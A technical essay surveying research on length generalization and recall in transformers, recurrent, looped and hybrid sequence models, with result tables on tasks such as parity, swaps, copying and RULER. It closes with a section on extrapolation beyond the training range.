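Length generalization means solving a task on inputs longer than any seen in training. Sometimes a model lacks the expressive power to do this, as is probably true of a transformer that plays the five-object shell game in a single pass. But transformers also fail on longer inputs in tasks they can express, such as parity, and so do many recurrent models.

### Three causes of failure

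A model can be right at every training length and wrong at the next for three different reasons:

- The architecture may have no solution that works at every length. A 12-layer transformer might track 100 swaps but have too few layers for 10,000, however much data it trains on.
- A general solution may exist, but training finds one that works only at the training lengths. On strings of up to 40 bits, a network could compute parity by counting the 1s and looking up the count in a table that runs from 0 to 40. A string with 41 ones has no entry.
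- The position codes may break. A longer input contains positions whose codes never occurred in training. Even a network with the right procedure then has to work with signals unlike any it has processed before.

The second cause is inductive bias. Telling the causes apart requires experiments that change the architecture, the training or the position codes one at a time.

### A comparison across the Chomsky hierarchy

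Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, and repeating a string twice needs a tape the machine can move along in both directions.

They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run of each design. The last design is a simple recurrent network with a tape attached.

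| Task | Guessing | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 |
| Repeating a string | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sorting | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 70.7 |

The recurrent networks solved all four tasks that need only a fixed number of states. The transformer solved just one of them, which requires comparing the first and last symbols. But it did far better than the simple recurrent network at sorting, where the answer depends only on how often each symbol occurs. Even in this early study, neither design generalized better on every task.

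Delétang and colleagues suspected that positional encodings keep transformers from generalizing to longer sequences. When a transformer reversed strings, its first-layer activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. But positional encodings can't be the whole explanation, because none of the five transformer versions they tested generalized on parity, including one without positional encodings. That version encounters no new encodings in a longer string, and it doesn't need order information to compute parity.

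They also point out that when a model fails, a general solution may still exist that their training did not find. Their transformers had to produce the whole answer at once, whereas language models generate one symbol at a time and can use their earlier output as input.

### How many examples each design needs

In principle, a developer could avoid the problem by training on every length that will occur in use. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data this would take, using more than 200,000 training runs. "Induction" here refers to the induction step of a mathematical proof. A recurrent model has to update its state with each input as it arrives, which favors learning a one-step rule that can be applied repeatedly. A transformer can recompute the state from the whole input at every position, so its architecture does less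 to favor such a rule.

Their main task was adding a sequence of numbers modulo m, which for m = 2 is parity. They compared three kinds of supervision. For the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0:

- With outcome supervision, the model learns only from the final total, 0.
- With chain-of-thought supervision, it reads the whole sequence and then writes 2 3 3 1 0.
- With per-token supervision, it gives the running total at each number as it reads.

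For each combination of model, task and supervision, the researchers searched for the smallest training set that was enough to learn the task. A set was large enough if at least one of 15 runs, with different learning rates and random seeds, was almost perfect on new sequences of the same lengths. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one, but each had about 4.7 million weights, not counting embeddings. The third model, the Dense-SSM, is a linear recurrent model with a full, input-dependent matrix.

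The table shows the number of training sequences each model needed when lengths varied evenly from 2 to 20.

| Task and supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, outcome | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Parity, chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| Parity, per token | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Addition modulo 5, chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| Addition modulo 5, per token | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

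Ten sequences give a model that learns a one-step rule plenty of evidence for addition modulo 5. The sequences have 11 numbers on average, so ten of them contain about 110 labelled updates, and there are only 25 combinations of a current total and a next number. The transformer, which has to compute each running total in a single pass without using its earlier answers, needed 2 million sequences.

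Chain-of-thought supervision reversed the order. The transformer could now read the previous total from its own text and add one number, so 1,700 sequences were enough. The LSTM needed 40 times as many, and the Dense-SSM did not learn the task. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the recurrent models' difficulty to limited memory, because these models have to hold the entire input in a fixed-size state before they start to write.

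The gap between designs therefore depends heavily on the form of the training data. But even when each model was trained on the form that worked best for it, the transformer needed about 20 times as many sequences as the LSTM and 170 times as many as the Dense-SSM.

### The sharing factor

To find out whether a model learns one procedure for all lengths or a separate one for each, Ebrahimi and colleagues define the sharing factor

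κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the smallest training set for learning length n alone and N_joint is the smallest for learning all lengths from 2 to L together. Suppose L = 10 and each of the nine lengths takes 100 sequences to learn separately, or 900 in total:

- If 300 sequences are enough for all lengths together, κ is 3. Practice at one length helps with the others, which suggests a shared procedure.
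- If it takes 900, κ is 1, as if the lengths were nine unrelated tasks.
- If it takes 3,000, κ is 0.3. Training nine separate models would need less data than training one model on the mixture.

For addition modulo 5, the LSTM and the Dense-SSM had sharing factors well above 1 under outcome and per-token supervision, and about 1 under chain of thought. The transformer's sharing factors were around 1 or lower under all three forms of supervision, and lowest (0.28) under chain of thought, from which it learned most efficiently. Mamba's were slightly higher than the transformer's under outcome and per-token supervision, but far lower than those of the other two recurrent models. The patterns were similar for rearrangements of five objects, and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, which use a newer kind of position encoding.

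The 0.28 is based on the number of sequences the transformer needed. With chain of thought, it needed 33 to learn length 5 alone and 30 to learn length 10 alone, but 1,100 to learn all lengths up to 10. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity.

The low κ could also reflect trouble finding the right input rather than trouble updating the state. When every sequence has ten numbers, the next number to add is always the same distance back in the text, so the model can find it by distance alone, but with mixed lengths that distance changes. Per-token supervision removes the need for this search, yet the transformer still shared little across lengths. It needed 9,200 sequences to learn length 20 alone and 2 million to learn all lengths up to 20.

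The models with high sharing factors were also the ones that generalized to longer inputs. On sequences twice the longest training length, transformers scored near chance under every kind of supervision. With per-token supervision, the Dense-SSM was perfect in nearly every setting, and the LSTM in most. With chain of thought, both did about as badly as the transformer. A recurrent architecture thus favours a reusable rule only when the task lets it process the input as it arrives. These models were small and trained only on synthetic data, so the exact ratios may not carry over to large language models.

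### Tasks on which transformers generalize

Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer to count from one given number to another. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The procedure is the same at any length: find the two numbers in the prompt, add one to the last number written, and stop on reaching the second.

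To predict which tasks will work, they used RASP, a programming language in which each basic operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. RASP has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language that limits what programs can do with positions.
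- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by program length in RASP-L. A recurrent model can compute parity with a very short program, a loop that updates one bit, but RASP-L has no loops. Zhou and colleagues found no short RASP-L program for ordinary parity or addition, and transformers failed to generalize on either task. When they changed the format of the input and the intermediate steps so that short programs existed, transformers generalized well on both. For another task, finding the most common symbol, a badly chosen format for the intermediate steps made generalization worse.

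The conjecture describes a pattern in the results but does not explain how training finds the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that a task is easy to learn because a short program can solve it, since a large network with random weights starts out mixing many computations together.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem. A program in their language, C-RASP, can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, it can check whether a string contains "ab" by counting the positions where b directly follows a and testing whether the count is at least one. Programs can use position only to look at nearby symbols or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every second position.

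The theorem concerns an idealized learner that, for each n, chooses nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. The theorem does not say how large n must be, and real training does not cover every short input or find the simplest solution.

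Huang and colleagues also proved that several tasks, including parity, have no C-RASP program, and that addition and copying arbitrary strings cannot be done by any solution in a wider class that the theorem covers. The argument for copying splits an input of length 2N in half. In a transformer of this restricted kind, all the information about the first half that is needed to process the second fits into a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of N, which is too short to encode an arbitrary string of N symbols.

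The theory predicted the results of real training well. The tests used 17 simple languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The theory has programs for 13 of them and a proof that none exist for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages and failed on the four. LSTMs, by contrast, do well on all 17.

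These four failures appear to come from the solution that training finds, since neither a lack of expressive power nor unfamiliar position codes explains them. All 17 languages are in TC⁰, and transformers can express the automata for languages such as parity. Each training string started at a random position, so the model had already seen the codes for later positions.

Transformers fail at a simple task in one of the four languages. Each string consists of the letters a, b and e, and the model has to tell whether the last letter other than e is a b. A recurrent model can store the latest a or b and ignore every e. A transformer has to pick out the latest of many similar positions, which it can't do by counting.

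A similar problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning and must find the latest value of a variable that has changed many times. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to chain of thought in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual positional encodings, the theory guarantees length generalization only for problems in TC⁰, even though chain of thought lets transformers express much more.

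One way around this limit is to change what the model writes. Each memory location gets its own label, and the model records a value only when it changes. If a bit starts at 0, it is now 1 exactly when changes to 1 outnumber changes to 0, so the model can find the latest value by counting. The number of labels has to grow with the size of the problem. With both techniques, the theory covers any computation, and in experiments they improved generalization on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements.

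### Errors that linear recurrent models cannot correct

Recurrent models have a different weakness. They pass any small error in the state to the next step. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a linear update cannot remove the errors that matter for state tracking.

Take a light whose state is 0 for off and 1 for on, with the update h → 1 − h for each flip. If the state starts at 0.1 instead of 0, it goes to 0.9, then 0.1, then 0.9, and the error never shrinks. The same happens in any linear model that tracks states exactly. Let F(h) = Ah + b be the combined effect of a series of updates that brings every state back to where it started, such as making the same swap twice. For two states with internal vectors c₁ and c₂,

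F(c₁) = c₁ and F(c₂) = c₂, so A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂.

The matrix A leaves the difference between the two states unchanged, so it also preserves any error that pushes c₁ towards c₂. Small errors accumulate until the model can no longer distinguish the states. A nonlinear update can correct such errors by pulling 0.1 towards 0 and 0.9 towards 1.

Chung and colleagues trained recurrent models on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table shows the length of the longest test sequences on which each model was at least 90 percent accurate, using the better of its one-layer and two-layer versions.

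| Model | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Rearranging three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | Linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Linear | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated recurrent network | Linear | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

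Parity is a weak test of error correction. Each flip reverses the sign of any existing error, so a constant error of ε per flip cancels after two flips, as h becomes 1 − h + ε and then h again. This may be why several linear models reached 1,000 steps on parity but only a few hundred on the other tasks.

The proof does not establish how soon a linear model will fail. The token-gated network, which uses a full matrix and a gate that depends only on the current input, stayed accurate for 1,000 steps on the rearrangement task, more than 16 times the training length. A long but finite range might be enough for many uses.

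To test the explanation, they compared how far each state's internal vectors had spread with the distance between the closest two states. The point where the spread reached half that distance predicted how long a model would stay accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. They also added noise to the state at step 20, and in the nonlinear networks the resulting error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It shrank in the Mamba models too, but only because their updates make everything in the state fade.

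### Looped and recurrent-depth transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more depth on harder problems without adding weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) used this approach for parity, addition and copying. These tasks have no known RASP-L program, but each can be solved by repeating a RASP-L step. The number of loops varied with the difficulty of the problem, and the models generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

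Loops help only under some conditions. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow 2 to 10 swaps of coloured balls among five owners, with one loop per swap. They wrote each swap as either a single symbol or a sentence of several words, and tested models with and without standard position codes. The table shows how often the smallest looped model got the whole final arrangement right.

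| Form of each swap | Position codes | 2–10 swaps (trained) | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | None | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| One symbol | Standard | 100% | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence | Standard | 100% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

With single symbols, adding position codes cut accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6 to 18.0 percent, while the architecture and task stayed the same. This is clear evidence that position codes can cause the failure. But leaving them out does not always work, because without them the model could not learn from sentences at all.

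Looping still improved accuracy. In the best format, an ordinary seven-layer transformer with about the same training compute got 28.1 percent right on 11 to 19 swaps. A larger looped model got 35.1 percent right on 20 to 40 swaps, where an ordinary 12-layer transformer got none right. But on 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models scored close to chance.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sends information along the sequence as well as up the layers. It splits eight layers into an encoder, which processes all tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them in order. At each token, the decoder receives its own final output from the previous token, so the chain of computation grows with the length of the input.

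This model and an ordinary eight-layer transformer were trained on the same 32-step sequences. Each step either swapped two of five objects or changed nothing. At 256 steps, eight times the training length, the version with four decoder layers gave the correct final arrangement 97.3 percent of the time. The ordinary transformer was correct 0.85 percent of the time, about the 0.83 percent expected from guessing. On parity, two versions trained on at most 40 bits were perfect at 256 bits in all three runs, while the ordinary transformer stayed at chance.

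The models were similar in size, and removing the feedback between tokens reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance by length 64, so the feedback very likely caused the gain. However, accuracy on swaps fell to an average of 55.7 percent at 512 steps and varied widely between runs. The model did little better than guessing when each step could be any rearrangement of five objects, and it failed on addition with numbers longer than the eight digits it had trained on. The best split also depended on the task, since versions with one decoder layer or none were near chance on 256 swaps.

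Feedback at every token also slows training; the version without it trained more than four times as fast. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens recovered some of the speed and kept accuracy on 64-bit parity at 99 percent, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100 to 20 percent.

How the loops are trained can matter as much as having them. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model, into a loop. They trained the kth pass through the loop to predict the arrangement after the first k swaps, and rescaled the internal vectors after each pass to keep their size constant. After training on at most 32 swaps, the model averaged 95.5 percent accuracy at 512 swaps. When the same pretrained model was trained to write out each arrangement as text, its accuracy was at chance by 256 swaps.

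In a related test that asked about one object at a time, leaving out the rescaling cut the range from at least 16 times the training length to about two times. Training the loops only on the final answer cut it to at most eight times. So the looped architecture could reach the long range, but only when training specified what each loop should compute.

Even then, looped models did not succeed reliably. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best looped run at each size was perfect on sequences 16 times the training length, but the averages over three runs were 72, 58 and 81 percent. Ordinary versions of the same models averaged between 18 and 22 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

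## Recall and copying in recurrent models

Recurrent models are better at tracking a changing state, but transformers are better at recall, which means retrieving a particular item from earlier in the input. Suppose a prompt contains a phone book and then asks for one person's number. When the question arrives, a transformer still has every entry in memory, while a recurrent model has only its fixed-size state, which it had to fill before the question came.

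### What a fixed-size state can hold

A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible settings. If two different strings leave a model in the same state, its later output is the same for both, so it can copy at most one of them correctly. A model with a 3-bit state can therefore copy at most 8 strings, which is half of the 16 four-digit binary strings and less than 1 percent of the 1,024 ten-digit ones.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) show in *Repeat After Me* that a recurrent model with b bits of state can exactly copy at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Dᴸ of random strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols. This limit applies to both linear and nonlinear recurrent models, however many weights they have. Ordinary text is more predictable than random strings and takes fewer bits to store, so a model may be able to copy longer passages of it.

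A transformer avoids this limit because it stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. At each step, it finds where the last n symbols occurred in the input and writes the symbol that came next. This method can fail only if the same n symbols occur twice, which for random strings has a probability below L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters, n = 5 and a string of 100 letters, this bound is less than 0.1 percent.

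The Olmo Hybrid model shows how large the difference in memory is in practice. According to Merrill, Li and colleagues, each of its recurrent layers has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 × 192 numbers, for a total of 552,960 numbers per layer. At 16-bit precision, this is about 8.8 million bits, whatever the length of the input. For an input of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer stores 268 million numbers, 485 times as many. If its heads share keys and values, as in many recent transformers, it stores 67 million.

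A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so a single recurrent layer with 8.8 million bits of state could still, in principle, store more than 500,000 tokens. Recurrent models fail at recall on far shorter inputs, which the counting argument can't explain.

### Failure far below the limit

Merrill, Li and colleagues also tested their small four-layer designs on recall alone, using programs that define a list of bits and then look up the bit at one position. They trained the models on lists of 128 bits. The table again shows each design's best run, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

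| Bits in the list | Transformer | Linear recurrent model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| 128 | 96% | 68% | 100% |

If the recurrent model retrieved some bits reliably and guessed the rest, it retrieved about 45 bits when there were 128 and about 42 when there were 64. These estimates are rough because each score comes from 256 test programs. But each recurrent layer had four heads with keys of length 64, so its state held at least 16,384 numbers, far more than it needed to store 128 bits. Negative eigenvalues, which matter so much for state tracking, made almost no difference.

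Part of the explanation may be how these models store items. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, set out the update rules of several linear recurrent models. Most are variations on

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

which adds a value v to the state S under a key k. To look something up, the model multiplies the state by a query q, which gives the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the match kᵢ·q between its key and the query. If the keys are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one key returns exactly that key's value. But keys of length d allow at most d such directions, and once there are more items than that, they interfere.

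With d = 2, three items can cause an error. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value +1, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each have the value −1. Looking up (1, 0) gives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Attention keeps the three pairs separate, and softmax can put nearly all the weight on the best match. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet reduce the interference by erasing what the state holds under a key before writing to it, but still at most d keys can be mutually orthogonal.

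### Copying and lookup experiments

Jelassi and colleagues first trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights, and a smaller LSTM, to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. After training on at most 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed almost immediately on longer strings, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A transformer with a position code that restricts some attention heads to the most recent tokens copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. The experiments date from early 2024, so they did not include newer linear recurrent models such as Gated DeltaNet.

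This transformer seems to have learned the lookup method. Its accuracy fell when the researchers repeated a sequence of five or more letters within the string, which suggests that it used about five letters to find its place. Transformers may therefore copy less accurately when text repeats itself.

The order of the input also mattered. In one task, the models read a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to produce what followed that sequence in the string. The recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, they were perfect on longer strings and did better than some of the transformers. They could then ignore everything that didn't match instead of storing the whole string.

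Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, all trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The transformers were also much better at copying passages of web text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt Mamba's copying more than the transformers', and the largest Mamba model could not copy any shuffled passages of 300 tokens.

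The data, objective and scale were closely matched, so this is good evidence of an architectural difference. The difference also persists in somewhat larger models. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) cites a comparison in which Mamba and Mamba-2 models with about 7 billion weights were much worse at phone-book lookup than a transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

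### How much recall matters for ordinary text

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) examines how much recall matters in normal text, rather than in unusual inputs such as random strings and phone books. It compares, token by token, the predictions of transformers and several more efficient designs trained on the Pile. It singles out tokens that complete a pair of words already used in the passage but rare in the training data. For example, if a text introduces someone called Tim Rice, a model can predict "Rice" the next time "Tim" appears.

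Such tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between the transformers and the other designs. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 (lower is better), compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size. On the remaining tokens, there was little or no gap.

The 82 percent figure does not directly apply to current recurrent models. The other designs (H3, Hyena and RWKV) combined information across positions with fixed filters, whereas Mamba and later models adjust what they store based on the input. Arora and colleagues found that adding input-dependent operations closed most of the gap.

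### Why writing out reasoning does not recover lost items

Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than its input cannot make up for poor recall by reasoning in writing before it answers. For long enough inputs, no amount of this chain of thought lets the model find the item at a given position, find what followed a given token, or check how often a token occurred. A transformer of constant size can do all three.

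In the proof, Alice runs the model on the list and gives Bob only its final state. Bob then enters a question and lets the model write out reasoning of any length before it answers. He could start again from the same state with any other question, so the state must contain the answers to all of them, and therefore the whole list. The written reasoning can't add information about the list, because the model computes it from that same state.

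Some problems require recall even though they don't appear to. Wen and colleagues also study the task of deciding whether a graph, a set of points joined by links, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. They encode a string of bits as a graph that is a tree only if two neighbouring bits differ, and reveal which two only at the end, so a model must be able to recall any part of the string. When they trained small models with chain of thought on such graphs, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, and the transformers did consistently better.

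They found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared a transformer with 1.3 billion weights to a Mamba model and a hybrid, both distilled from the transformer, or trained to imitate it. All three could answer the 350 chosen questions when given only the two relevant paragraphs. When the researchers mixed in up to six other paragraphs, Mamba's accuracy fell the most, and the hybrid did significantly better than Mamba with only four attention layers. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so input length was not the main problem.

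Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single transformer layer to the end of a linear recurrent model is enough, in theory, for it to solve all of these retrieval problems.

### Recall in large recurrent and hybrid models

Merrill, Li and colleagues ran several large models on RULER, a set of long-context tests that includes retrieval, question answering and following chains of references. The table shows scores out of 100 by input length in tokens. A dash means they gave no score.

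| Model | Layers with full attention | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba 7B | None | 68.2 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| xLSTM 7B | None | 28.6 | 12.4 | – | – |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 8% | 84.1 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 15% | 96.2 | 93.8 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 25% | 88.5 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 25% | 92.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
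| Olmo 3 7B (transformer) | 25% | 94.9 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B (transformer) | 100% | 95.5 | 93.5 | 90.1 | – |

The two purely recurrent models scored far below the rest. The models had different training data, and some trained on longer inputs than others, so the scores at 64,000 tokens reflect length generalization as well as recall. The gap at 4,000 tokens is therefore more informative. Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 and Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7, though they have about the same number of weights and trained on about the same amount of text.

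Even the transformers don't all use full attention in every layer. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each token can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens.

### How little attention is enough

To measure the effect of the mix directly, Wang and colleagues trained 72 models on the same web text, varying the type of linear recurrent layer and the ratio of these layers to full attention layers. The table gives RULER scores for models with 1.3 billion weights. The average covers four recurrent designs, and the last two columns show two of them, Gated DeltaNet and GLA. GLA does not erase old items before writing new ones.

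| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Average | Gated DeltaNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 25.6 | 35.6 | 14.4 |
| 24 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 29.3 |
| 12 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 39.0 | 42.5 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Transformer, for comparison | 42.3 | | |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid matched the transformer on recall with one attention layer for every six recurrent layers. The GLA hybrid stayed well behind even when one in four layers used attention, so the type of recurrent layer matters too. Average scores on common-sense and language tests, however, stayed between 47.2 and 48.0 percent at every ratio. A developer who chose the ratio by such tests alone could miss a large loss of recall. Wang and colleagues tested inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs may need a different ratio.

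Recall may not require whole layers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) traces retrieval to a few heads that work in two stages. In a list with lines such as "scallops: 50", a "gather" head first collects the name and number into the line break after them. A later "aggregate" head searches the line breaks for the one that matches the question. State-space models learn a less precise version of this procedure.

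In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this finding to build hybrids with very little attention. They disabled each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much the model's accuracy fell on a synthetic lookup task. They then kept the most important heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones and trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. The last two columns give average scores as a percentage of the original model's.

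| Attention heads kept | Synthetic lookup | Finding facts in web pages | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 75.3% | 98.2% | 103.0% |

Ten attention heads, or 2 percent of the total, restored most of the lost recall, while the knowledge tasks needed none. The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because the retrieval-heavy group includes the lookup task that Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without that task, the score rises from about 66 percent with no attention heads to 93 percent with ten. With the heads in place, the researchers could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with little loss in performance, which suggests that much of a large state compensates for missing attention.

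These heads had already learned to retrieve in the original transformer, so the experiment does not show that a hybrid trained from scratch could retrieve with only ten. The top 20 are also spread across 11 layers. This may be why hybrids that keep or replace whole layers need more attention heads, and why the choice of layers matters as well as their number, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) argues.

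Long-range recall in hybrid models depends disproportionately on the few layers with full attention, which makes it easier to damage. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning hybrids on chains of thought can break this recall.

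## Predictions outside the range of the training data

An input can fall outside the range of the training data because it is a longer sequence or because its values are unlike those in training. For example, a model trained on temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees has no examples of what to predict at 45. Its prediction then depends on its design, the form of its inputs and how it was trained.

### One curve, two continuations

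Between −π and π, sin(x) is almost identical to the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

The sine and the polynomial differ by less than 1.1 percent there, but at x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Enough precise measurements inside the interval would distinguish these two curves, but none could exclude a curve that equals sin(x) up to π and differs from it beyond that point.

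Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that noise makes the choice even harder. Suppose two candidate curves differ by ε on the training range (as a root mean square) and the noise has standard deviation σ. With n examples, no method, including cross-validation, can guarantee more than a Φ(√n·ε/2σ) chance of picking the right curve, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and n = 100, the limit is 60 percent. Ten thousand examples raise it to 99 percent, but the limit is lower for curves that differ by less, and such curves always exist.

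They then trained two identical networks on sin(x) between −π and π. One received x as input, and the other received sin(x) and cos(x). They ran the same comparison on two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series.

| Model | Input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
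| Network trained from scratch | sin(x), cos(x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin(x), cos(x) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | Series only | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | Series with sine and cosine | – | 1.0% |

The two trained networks fit the training data equally well, so their training loss would not reveal the difference. The second succeeds because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so every test input coincides with a training input and the network no longer has to extrapolate. But this builds in the assumption that the curve repeats. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the same network's error would have been 99.8 percent.

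TimesFM did fairly well even without the extra inputs, apparently because of its pretraining. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the polynomial, it still continued the series as a sine wave.

A model given suitable inputs may still predict poorly outside its training range. The curves x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they reach 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, but the test inputs still lie outside the training range, so the model has to extend the line. Of the two models compared here, a linear regression and a neural network, only the regression is designed to do that. Both were trained on the logarithms of noisy data between 1 and 2. Between 2 and 10, the regression had an error of 3.2 percent and the neural network had an error of 83.3 percent.

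### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes r(z) = max(0, z), so it is flat on one side of a kink and a straight slope on the other. A network with one hidden layer of these units adds up many such pieces. For example,

f(x) = −(2/π)(x + π) + (4/π)·r(x + π/2) − (4/π)·r(x − π/2)

is a rough fit to sin(x) between −π and π, with an error of at most 0.21. (The first term can itself be built from two ReLUs, because z = r(z) − r(−z).) Its slope changes at −π/2 and π/2. Beyond π/2, no unit has another kink, so the last slope, −2/π, continues forever.

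| x | π/2 | π | 3π/2 | 2π | 5π/2 | 3π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f(x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

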